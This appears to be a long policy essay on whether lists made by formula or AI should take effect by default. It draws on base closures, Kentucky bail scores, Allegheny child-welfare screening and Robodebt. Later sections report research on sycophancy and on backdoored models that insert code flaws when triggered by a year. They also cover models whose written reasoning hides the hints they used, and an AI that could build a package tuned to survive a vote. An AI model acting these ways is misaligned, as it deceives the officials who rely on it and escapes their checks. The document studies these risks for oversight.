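The base-closure process itself may have worked less well over successive rounds. Brito cites a dissertation by Brian Kehl, who thought that interest groups learned from each round how to influence the process. By Kehl's count, 16 of the 18 bases that commissions took off the Pentagon's lists in 1991, 1993 and 1995 were in states with a senator on one of the main defense committees. This may not show influence, since many of the bases that closed may have been in such states too. By 2005 Texas had a "BRAC Response Strike Force", and Illinois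 spent $3 million on lobbying. Brito concluded that this kind of process works best the first time, before its opponents are ready and while the easy choices remain.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The Public Buildings Reform Board must send its final list of recommendations to OMB by December 2026, when it is due to close, according to News From The States. In March 2026, The Washington Times reported that the Board was studying the Agriculture Department's South Building, which GSA said was only 15% occupied. The Board now estimates that the federal buildings GSA manages may need up to $50 billion in postponed repairs, so a list the size of the previous one would barely reduce the backlog.

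Most other proposals are about the budget. Robyn thought a panel of outside experts might help if it only gave advice, and suggested creating one in early 2025 because large tax cuts were due to expire that December. Congress extended most of them in July 2025 on a nearly party-line vote, without such a panel. She also mentioned bills for a BRAC-like process to move radio spectrum from government to commercial use. Spectrum suits this process better than the budget does because it comes in separate bands that a commission could compare.

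Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute wants a BRAC-like process for benefit programs. An article in National Review praised her idea for tackling the political obstacles to reform, which it described as the hardest part. Her proposal has poor prospects by Mayer's and Robyn's tests, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about how much of the funding gap to close with taxes and how much with benefit cuts. A commission would therefore be settling the main dispute instead of carrying out an agreed aim.

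In May 2025 Conversable Economist suggested that Congress itself could settle that dispute first by setting one target for spending cuts and another for tax increases. Two committees would then work out how to meet the targets. Members could still amend the results, but anyone who wanted to spare one program would have to find the same amount elsewhere. This would protect the total while leaving the individual choices open, which is nearly the opposite of BRAC. Congress would still have to agree on the two targets, and the plan has no default if it does not.

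Social Security already has a default outcome if Congress does not act. The 1983 law is expected to keep the program solvent only until the early 2030s, and after that benefits will have to fall to what the program's income can cover. A similar shortage forced the parties to negotiate in 1983, and another will come whether or not Congress appoints a commission.

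## Algorithmic recommendations that already carry default force

Some governments have given formula-based recommendations the same default force as a BRAC list. Each recommendation concerns one person, such as a defendant, a child or a welfare recipient. Officials have therefore handled thousands of them, compared with only five BRAC lists, so researchers can measure how often officials depart from the default.

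### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a court officer added up points for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed a court date. A total of 0 to 5 meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, 6 to 13 a moderate risk and 14 to 24 a high risk.

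House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required judges to release defendants scored as low or moderate risk without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Something like "flight risk" was enough. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. An officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

The legislature had set an ambitious cutoff. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that about 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been sparing only 32% of all defendants money bail. To match existing practice, the presumption would have needed a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14. The same scores could have supported either rule, so the cutoff was a political choice about how many people to release.

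The law raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail from 31% to about 46%. Judges still demanded money from more than half of these defendants, although the law had marked them for release without it.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of defendants released before trial. Many defendants manage to pay money bail, and no longer requiring it from them does not free anyone who would have stayed in jail. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose.

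Stevenson found that even the change in bail-setting did not last, as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody monitored how judges used the scores, and judges who ignored them faced no penalty. The state also stopped using the 2011 formula in July 2013, so the presumption was not based on the same score throughout.

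Judges elsewhere were just as selective. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and found that judges varied widely in how far they followed the tools, and that the tools had little effect on incarceration. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had treated the same label as a sign of low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

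Some departures happened before a judge was involved. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who worked in pretrial systems in eight jurisdictions and found that the officers who administer the scores can also override them.

Whether easy overrides are a flaw depends on how good the overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. A rule that forbade overrides would have improved the decisions of most judges but worsened those of the best.

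### Whether the recommendation gave judges cover

A recommendation can change a judge's decision by adding new information about the defendant. Kentucky's recommendations could add little, because officers could already tell judges the risk level before the law passed. Albright reasoned that if judges cared only about information, attaching a recommendation to a risk level they already knew would not change their decisions.

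In her alternative model, judges worry about their reputations, and everyone can see when someone they released commits a crime, but nobody finds out when someone they jailed would have behaved well. To use invented numbers, if setting money bail does an expected harm of 1 to a judge's reputation and a crime by someone he released does a harm of 10, he will release without money bail only defendants with less than a 10% chance of misconduct. If following a recommendation reduces the harm from such a crime to 4, he will release everyone below 25% without money bail.

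Albright tested the two theories on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, who were nearly alike except that the recommendation covered only those below it. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points were a rise of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

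The law also required officers to report the risk level, which some may not have done before, so part of the rise could have come from new information. To estimate how much, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

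The correction's accuracy depends on the data from before the law, which cover less than three months. But a simpler check gives a similar answer. Even without a score, judges could see that someone with no risk factors who was arrested for a misdemeanor was a low risk. About 66% of these defendants already avoided money bail, and the share still rose by about 15 points.

Albright also cites two studies from other settings. David Hausman found that releases fell by half after the federal immigration enforcement agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that judges gave longer or shorter sentences when the recommended range was wrong.

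This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own. The evidence that it works by protecting judges from blame is much weaker, because Albright infers this from the fit with her model and from anecdotes. In one, judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In another, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail, contrary to a risk assessment, committed a lethal crime.

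Nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected or received. They may have followed the presumption because they respected the legislature or because it was easier than giving a reason, and either motive would have produced the same rise. The fade is also hard to explain if judges were following the presumption for political cover, because they could point to the law as easily in 2016 as in 2011. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that politicized systems for selecting and keeping judges undermine such reforms. If the law had completely protected judges from voters, political pressure would have given them little reason to override it.

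### A supervisor's override in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, used a default in the opposite direction, toward intervention. When somebody phones its child-welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records to estimate the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The score was only advice for most calls, but the county investigated the highest-scoring ones by default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

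Staff often departed from the tool, and did so with some skill. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account, which the model did not use.

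Overrides also changed who came under investigation. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have exceeded the share of white children by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions, because they may have closed cases in which children were in danger.

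Judges at least partly followed wrong guidelines when there were sentencing mistakes, while screeners resisted wrong scores during the Allegheny fault. One likely reason is that the screeners had relevant information the tool lacked, and the score could contradict what they had just heard on the phone.

### Australia's automated debts

In both American cases, the person who could object was a public official with little at risk, whereas in Australia's Robodebt scheme the burden of objecting fell on the person who stood to lose money.

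Australian welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks, and the government compared those reports with annual figures from the tax office. Until 2016, staff investigated discrepancies before demanding money. Under the new system, the government asked recipients to explain discrepancies themselves, often years later. If they did not reply or could not produce payslips, a program spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

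The arithmetic was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the remaining 13 fortnights while on benefits. The program would average those earnings over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, and treat the 13 correct reports as false.

In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal.

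Hundreds of thousands of people had paid money they did not owe, so their failure to object did not show that the claims were right. Some had lost their records or never saw the letter, and many assumed that the government had checked. Each faced a large department alone over a sum too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A town about to lose its base could at least count on its member of Congress, and opponents of a closure list were guaranteed a vote on it.

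| Procedure | What happened if nobody objected | Who could object | What an objection took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Release without money bail, for low and moderate scores | The judge | A few words on the phone |
| Allegheny hotline | An investigation, for the highest scores | The screener, with a supervisor | The supervisor's approval |
| Robodebt | The debt stood | The recipient | Old payslips or other records |
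| BRAC | The bases closed | Congress | A law rejecting the whole list, probably over a veto |

### Do people blame officials less for following a machine?

Robodebt's recipients gained nothing from leaving the default alone, but an official who follows a recommendation might gain protection from blame if the public accepts the excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two samples of Americans, of 923 and 1,842 people.

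Participants read about a judge deciding whether to jail a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. In every version the judge granted probation, and the man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In the others he had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of jail. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

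A judge who followed the algorithm's advice received more blame than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale, and a judge who rejected the advice received about 6% more. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The probation officer's advice did not protect the judge from blame significantly better than the algorithm's.

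The differences were small and did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. In a second experiment on a new sample, Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between a judge advised by the algorithm and one who decided alone. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up his duty to use his own judgment. People who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for rejecting the advice than people who distrusted experts did.

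A laboratory experiment produced a different result. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve up to ten logic puzzles in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether his own answers or an agent's would determine another player's payment. For some the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the human participants. The player whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's earnings at no cost.

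When the result was bad, players treated the chooser significantly better if he had relied on the algorithm than if he had relied on a person. When the result was good, the choice of agent made no difference. Participants did not seem to expect the better treatment, since they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm. If officials are equally unaware, relying on an algorithm may protect them without that protection influencing their decisions.

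The two experiments measured different things. In the laboratory, the chooser handed over the task completely, like participants in earlier experiments who delegated an unfair choice to another person. The judge took advice but still made the decision himself, which may be why people still held him responsible. The stakes were also a few euros in the laboratory and a death in the judge's case.

Institutions may get even less protection than individuals. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that participants did not hold public organizations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

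Kentucky's judges could still have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, even if voters would have blamed them just as much, because Albright's model depends on how judges expect voters to react. Ozer and colleagues also tested only one kind of mistake, a release that led to a death. A judge who follows a recommendation to jail someone harmless may never be blamed, because the error stays hidden.

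### From single cases to a whole list

Kentucky's judges could reject one recommendation and keep the rest, which members of Congress could not do with a closure list. They did so thousands of times, and within five years these small departures had undone more than half of the law's initial effect. Before 1988, Congress had similarly worn down the Defense Department's closures one rider or lawsuit at a time. The Kentucky record therefore supports the view that a default is weak if people can easily override it case by case. It does not show how a legislature would treat a list it could only accept or reject as a whole, because no Kentucky judge faced that choice.

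The Allegheny staff could override a wrong score because each family came to them separately and they knew something about it. Under an all-or-nothing vote, members of Congress who spotted a mistake in the 2005 closure list could not correct it. But the discretion that let screeners correct errors also let Kentucky's judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, and an unamendable package would have prevented that too.

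The blame experiments are harder to apply to a package. Participants judged one official for one decision that led to one death, so the connection was easy to see. A member of Congress shares responsibility for a package with hundreds of colleagues, and the package hurts some of his voters while helping others. In the experiments, people who had handed over the whole decision escaped some punishment, and a legislator who lets a machine's list take effect seems more like them than like the judge. But he could have stopped the list, and his voters might blame him for that, as participants blamed the judge.

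None of the field cases involved a language model. Kentucky's officers added up points, Allegheny used a statistical model, and Robodebt used division. Each gave the decision-maker a number or a label, with no argument to examine. A language model can write pages of reasons for each item on a list, which might help an official find the weak items or persuade him to stop looking.

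## Whether AI-generated policy packages should take effect by default

Governments have begun using language models to draft regulations and choose old ones to repeal. No government appears to have let an AI-generated package take effect by default. In 2025, however, officials in Washington asked agency staff to start from an AI-generated list of repeals and justify any changes.

### What governments were doing in 2025 and 2026

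Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* describes a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk helped to create. The presentation claimed that DOGE's software had found that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". Agencies were supposed to finish their own lists by September 1, 2025, and DOGE would then merge them into one. The software looked for rules that the law no longer required, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

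DOGE also pitched a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the software marked each housing regulation as keep, delete or partly delete, lawyers reviewed the results, and staff made the final decision. But the instructions called the eliminations "the default case", and people had to write a reason in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed. Kentucky's judges had worked under a similar presumption when setting bail.

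The Daily Beast reported that one HUD employee said the AI had made several errors, including about what the underlying statute allowed. It is unclear whether any repeal resulted. HUD did not tell FedScoop whether it had deployed SweetREX, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. The government's 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules (Revell 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T*). That is less than 1% of 100,000, though the two counts may not be comparable, since one rulemaking can repeal many provisions.

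Other agencies have used AI for parts of the same work. The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Democracy Forward, a legal group requesting records on the administration's use of AI, says the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed using AI to repeal guidance documents. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule.

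The Transportation Department went further and planned to have Google's Gemini model write the rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that a presenter demonstrating Gemini to more than 100 employees had told them it could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, still unpublished.

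The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan, a system that would monitor the effects of laws and propose amendments. The government's January 2026 white paper on the system keeps people as the decision-makers "at every critical point", according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). In November Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the system should shorten the process of issuing laws by up to 70%, and that the government hoped to open it to officials and legislators in 2027. Specialists would review the system's drafts, according to Al Bayan's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

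Both governments say that people will decide. The HUD instructions changed how much effort each decision took, and a default can have much of its effect this way without any change in the law.

### The case for default force

The argument for going further, and giving an AI's package the legal status of a BRAC list, rests on three premises:

1. The advice is good, so adopting the whole package would leave the public better off than ignoring it.
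2. Leaders would ignore it anyway for local reasons, such as jobs in a district or pressure from one industry.
3. A package that nobody can amend, and that takes effect unless someone stops it, defeats those reasons.

If all three hold, the argument is strong, because good advice has very little value when leaders predictably ignore it, as Congress did for a decade with advice about bases.

The least certain premise is that the advice would be good. A model can read every regulation an agency has ever issued, which no human team can do, and the National Academy of Public Administration has published the case for using text analysis to find duplication and review old rules. But a model's list depends on what its operators ask for. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that DOGE built SweetREX to find rules that imposed costs on private businesses,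 limited innovation or used racial classifications. A tool with those instructions will find many such rules, whether or not their benefits exceed their costs.

Language models also tend to agree with their users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The lawyer Jordan Ascher warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that a model will probably produce weak but plausible arguments if the user's wording invites them, and that over a long conversation it can come to treat the user's assumptions as established facts. The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions.

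Broughel's point could support either side. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes, and a supporter of default force could agree that good advice needs an institution to ensure it is acted on. But default force would make the advice harder to refuse without improving it, including when an agency had used the tool to justify what it already wanted.

The premise that leaders refuse advice for local reasons fits military bases well, because members of Congress who fought for their own base often accepted closures elsewhere. But people also refuse advice because it is wrong or because they do not share its aim. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County overrode scores that were wrong, while most of the fight over the federal budget comes from disagreement about aims. A default suppresses all three kinds of refusal equally, so anyone proposing one should have evidence that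 most refusals have local motives. Nobody has collected that evidence for housing regulations.

Finally, combining policies into a single package overcomes local objections only when few members lose. The BRAC lists left most districts alone, and members had agreed that some bases must close before they knew which ones would be listed. An AI can combine any policies into a package, but it cannot create either of those conditions.

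### Three invented lists

How much the default matters depends on what is in the package. An AI system might draw up a list of federal buildings to sell, a list of regulations to repeal, or a national budget.

#### Surplus buildings

The system compares every federal office building on occupancy, repair costs and likely sale price, and recommends selling 60 of them. Most people agree with the goal, since hardly anyone wants the government to heat empty offices. The buildings can also be compared with each other because the main costs and gains are in money.

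People could check this list in time. If two inspectors spent three days on each building, the whole list would take 360 days of work, which a staff of 12 could finish in six weeks. The 1995 base commission visited 167 sites within about four months. Inspections would matter because records leave things out. The Cohen building in Washington was on an approved list before officials reported that it shared heating with its neighbor.

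The Public Buildings Reform Board and the White House budget office already handle sales of federal buildings, so they would be accountable for the choice. But letting AI-generated packages take effect by default would add little here, because approved sales need no vote in Congress and the real limit is the money to prepare buildings. AI could help the Board find more candidates for sale without changing their legal status.

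#### Regulations

Suppose the system lists 100,000 regulations for repeal. Most people would agree to remove obsolete rules, but the parties disagree deeply about how much the government should regulate. The DOGE test, which asks whether a rule is "no longer required by law," hides part of that disagreement. A statute may allow a safety rule without requiring it, so the test covers many rules that an agency chose to write for good reasons.

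The items are also hard to compare. HUD's regulations include a ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and provisions for legal aid in foreclosures, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against the cost of compliance.

Checking the list of 100,000 rules would be close to impossible. At one hour per rule, it would take 417 lawyers working full time for six weeks, and an hour is very little time to find out who relies on a rule. The Transportation Department alone had lost more than 100 lawyers in the year before it turned to Gemini. By contrast, 117 lawyers could review a list of 702 rules in the same six weeks, even at 40 hours per rule.

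A reviewer who checked each item carefully could still miss some mistakes. Suppose two agencies require the same warning label on a product, and the system recommends repealing each rule as a duplicate of the other. Each recommendation is correct by itself, but adopting both would abolish the label. To catch such mistakes, reviewers would have to examine how the items interact, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items.

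An agency head could answer for the repeals he adopted. He could hardly answer for 100,000 of them.

#### A national budget

Letting an AI-generated budget take effect by default looks tempting because the current default is so bad. If Congress does not pass its annual funding bills, many federal agencies have to shut down. An AI-generated budget would keep them open, and almost any sensible budget is better than a shutdown.

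If an AI's budget took effect whenever negotiations failed, the party that preferred that budget would have no reason to compromise, so the people who wrote the system's instructions would have settled much of the dispute in advance. Members of Congress also disagree about what the system's goals should be, including the size of government, who should pay for it and how much debt is safe. Any balance among those goals would favor some members' views over others.

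Accountants could check the package's totals quickly, but nobody could work out in 45 days what thousands of changes to taxes and benefits would do to households. Almost every district would lose something, so a majority might well combine to reject the package or rewrite the rules, as Congress did with the automatic cuts of the 1980s. If the aim is only to prevent shutdowns, Congress could let the previous year's spending continue, which requires no AI.

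| List | Is the goal agreed? | Are the items comparable? | Can people check the losses in time? | Who would answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 surplus buildings | Mostly | Yes, mainly in money | Yes, by visiting them | The Board and the budget office |
| 100,000 regulations | Only for obsolete rules | Often not | No, though a few hundred would be possible | An agency head, in name |
| National budget | No | No | The totals, but not the effects | Congress, unless it let the default run |

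The case for letting a list take effect by default is therefore strongest for the one that needs it least and weakest for the two that would bring the largest change.

### Objections that BRAC did not face

#### Speed and repetition

BRAC ran five times in 17 years. DOGE claimed that SweetREX could cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was far too low, because such reviews often took weeks. Zerzan said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini, and described the aim as "flooding the zone".

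If AI-generated packages take effect by default, submitting a large number of them favors whoever writes them, because every package that nobody has time to study becomes law. A fast system could also respond to a rejection by submitting a slightly different package the next day, which would give its operators the power of an agenda setter who can keep making new proposals.

Congress could fix much of this by naming the years in which a package may appear, as it did in 1990, and by capping the number of items. It could base the cap on Ascher's rule that agencies should limit their use of AI to what humans have the capacity to review.

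#### A list built to survive

A system that can predict votes could build a package with just enough support to survive, even if it leaves most members worse off. In the invented legislature of ten members, the list of six closures left four members at plus 2.4 and six at minus 0.6. It survived because the four were enough to sustain the President's veto of a resolution rejecting it.

Suppose the list's author adds a favor for some outside interest that leaves every member 2.3 worse off. The four supporters are still ahead by 0.1 each, so they vote to keep the list and it stands. The other six fall to minus 2.9 each, leaving the ten members 17 worse off in total than they would be without the list. An author who did not know exactly how much the four would tolerate might not risk adding so much.

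Human commissioners can also design a package with votes in mind, and the service secretaries reportedly agreed among themselves in 1990 how to divide the base closures. But such a scheme would need most of a commission to cooperate and nobody to leak it. An AI system might need only one instruction, or none if its developers had trained it to produce recommendations that officials accept.

Auditors could partly guard against political bias by running the system again after swapping the states and representatives of otherwise similar buildings. If the list changed, politics had influenced it. Human commissions can't be tested this way, since no one could rerun the 1993 commission with a chairman from somewhere other than New Jersey. The test is imperfect because a model may recognize a building from its size or history even after the swap.

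#### The same mistake in every item

If a system makes unrelated mistakes in 5% of 1,000 items, about 50 are wrong. Reviewers who check 100 at random will probably find about five and can estimate the error rate, but they will not know which of the other 900 items contain the remaining 45 or so. In an all-or-nothing vote, legislators could approve the package only by accepting errors they knew were there.

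A sample can reveal a mistake that many items share. If one misreading of a statute spoiled 400 of the 1,000 items, a sample of 100 would contain about 40 of them. Reviewers who knew the right reading would almost certainly notice the mistake, but they could easily miss it if they relied on the same model to check its own work. DOGE's documents gave SweetREX a 2024 Supreme Court ruling as a standard for judging whether regulations complied. The ruling told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and the former Labor Department employee thought it too vague for a model to apply. Any error in applying it could have affected every HUD rule.

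Human commissions have had this problem too. The Defense Department's cost model misjudged construction throughout the 2005 list. This strengthens the objection, because the error cost billions of dollars and the House could not have removed it from the list.

#### Nobody to question

Base commissioners had to explain the changes they made. A language model can explain a result on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Lee reports that Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI education center at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

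People may not know when an agency has used AI to write a rule. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed. She insists that "policy decisions are human terrain" in her abstract, which is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

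Human officials are not always open either, as the secretive 1988 commission showed. An agency could keep every prompt and output of an AI system, which would be a better record than most commissions left. Even with that record, no one would risk a job or reputation over a bad answer.

### How far tests can establish honesty

Supporters might reply that a government could test the system before trusting it, and some tests are useful. Ascher suggests asking a model the same question several times, because its answers vary by chance and disagreement among them reveals uncertainty. He also suggests having it summarize the comments on past rules and comparing the result with the agency's own analysis. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong after he told it to be candid. That is encouraging, but it is one lawyer's experience,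 and he could not tell whether the instruction or the model's design was responsible.

Tests on past cases are also weak evidence of how well a model would draw up a new list. A model asked to choose bases for closure in 1995 was probably trained on accounts of the 1995 round, so a good answer may come from memory.

Deliberate or hidden faults are harder to find. In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions reported training models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that good behavior in tests cannot rule out such faults. It does not show that ordinary models have them, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

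A model's explanations are also unreliable evidence of how it reached a recommendation. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model questions with hints to the answer. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an official reading ten pages of reasons for closing a building would still not know whether those reasons had produced the recommendation.

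Tests can thus expose a bad system, but they can't prove that another one is honest. The best protection is to choose decisions whose results people can check directly, so that the system's honesty matters less. An inspector can count the empty desks in an office without trusting the model that recommended selling it. There may be no comparable way to check the effects of repealing a housing rule.

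### Who must adopt the list

In the United States, an AI-generated list that no appointed officer had adopted would probably not bind anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people who exercise significant authority under federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, by the President, a court or a department head. An AI system cannot take an oath, hold an office or be removed from one. No court seems to have ruled on whether this rule applies to AI, but it is hard to see how a machine could hold power that the Constitution denies to an improperly appointed person.

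The 1990 ruling that upheld the first base closures does not solve this problem, because the court did not consider whether Congress could give the power to something other than an official.

However, adopting a package could require little action. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a program that subsidizes phone and internet service, in which a private company estimates the costs that determine what telecommunications firms must pay. Under the Federal Communications Commission's rules, the figures count as approved if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted this because the company only advises and the Commission has the final say. So the law already allows some defaults that no appointed official wrote. But the company was doing arithmetic under the Commission's rules, whereas deciding which regulations to repeal involves policy choices.

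Regulations face an extra barrier because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to follow the same process to repeal a rule as to make one. As Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, they must publish a proposal, take comments and justify the final rule in detail, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks a reasonable explanation. An agency would struggle to provide that explanation if it repealed rules because nobody had objected to a spreadsheet. Congress could change the process by statute, as it did for base closures.

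Congress could also enact an AI-written list as an ordinary law, since the Constitution does not restrict who drafts a bill. This would remove the legal problem, but the list would no longer take effect by default.

### Four remedies

Having a person adopt the package would satisfy the courts, but it can become a formality. The BRAC law did not require the President to read the list he approved. The Transportation Department employees who saw the Gemini demonstration feared that their job would be to proofread. Ascher shares this worry because people who check fluent, confident text grow complacent, and those who stop doing the analysis lose the skill.

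The HUD spreadsheet required staff to give reasons only when they disagreed with a deletion. A better rule would require a named official to write why each item belongs on the list before it is added. This would deliberately slow the work down and limit the list to items people had examined.

AI would be most useful as staff to a human commission modeled on BRAC. Commissioners would settle the criteria before seeing any candidates' names, use AI to screen every candidate, visit the sites it picked, hold hearings and sign the result. In 2005, the commission's staff had too little time to separate the Defense Department's bundled moves. An AI model could have done this in days, and the staff could have checked its arithmetic. It would still have depended on the Department's figures and on the company that built it. Ascher raises such a company's influence over public decisions as a separate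 concern.

Expiry dates suit regulations better than buildings, because a government cannot easily reverse the sale of a building. If a repeal lapsed after three years unless the agency renewed it, officials could see what went wrong and let the old rule return. Businesses would dislike the uncertainty, and some would keep following the old rule to be safe, which would hide the effects of repealing it. An expiry date on the authority itself works for any list, because Congress then has to decide whether the last package was good enough to justify another.

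**A right to strike single items** would deal with the mistakes that an all-or-nothing vote preserves, but it would also let members rescue their own projects and bring back the vote trading that packages are meant to prevent. A narrower right might avoid this by letting an auditor such as the GAO remove an item before the list reached Congress if it found a factual error, such as an overlooked shared heating system. Members could not use the right themselves or object on grounds of policy. This would have helped with the Cohen building, but it could not have settled whether moving thousands of defense workers out of northern Virginia in 2005 was worth the disruption.

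**A duty to explain refusal** is the mildest remedy because recommendations would no longer take effect by default. Leaders could turn down any recommendation but would have to publish their reasons by a fixed date. Kentucky's experience suggests that this does little when a two-word answer is enough and nobody reads the answers, so a body would have to review them and report on them.

One advantage it has over the other three, for a system whose quality nobody yet knows, is that each refusal would leave a record. After a few years, researchers could use those records to see how often the officials had been right. If the officials had mostly been protecting local interests, supporters of letting packages take effect by default would have the evidence they now lack. But if most refusals had caught errors, a default would have turned those errors into law.
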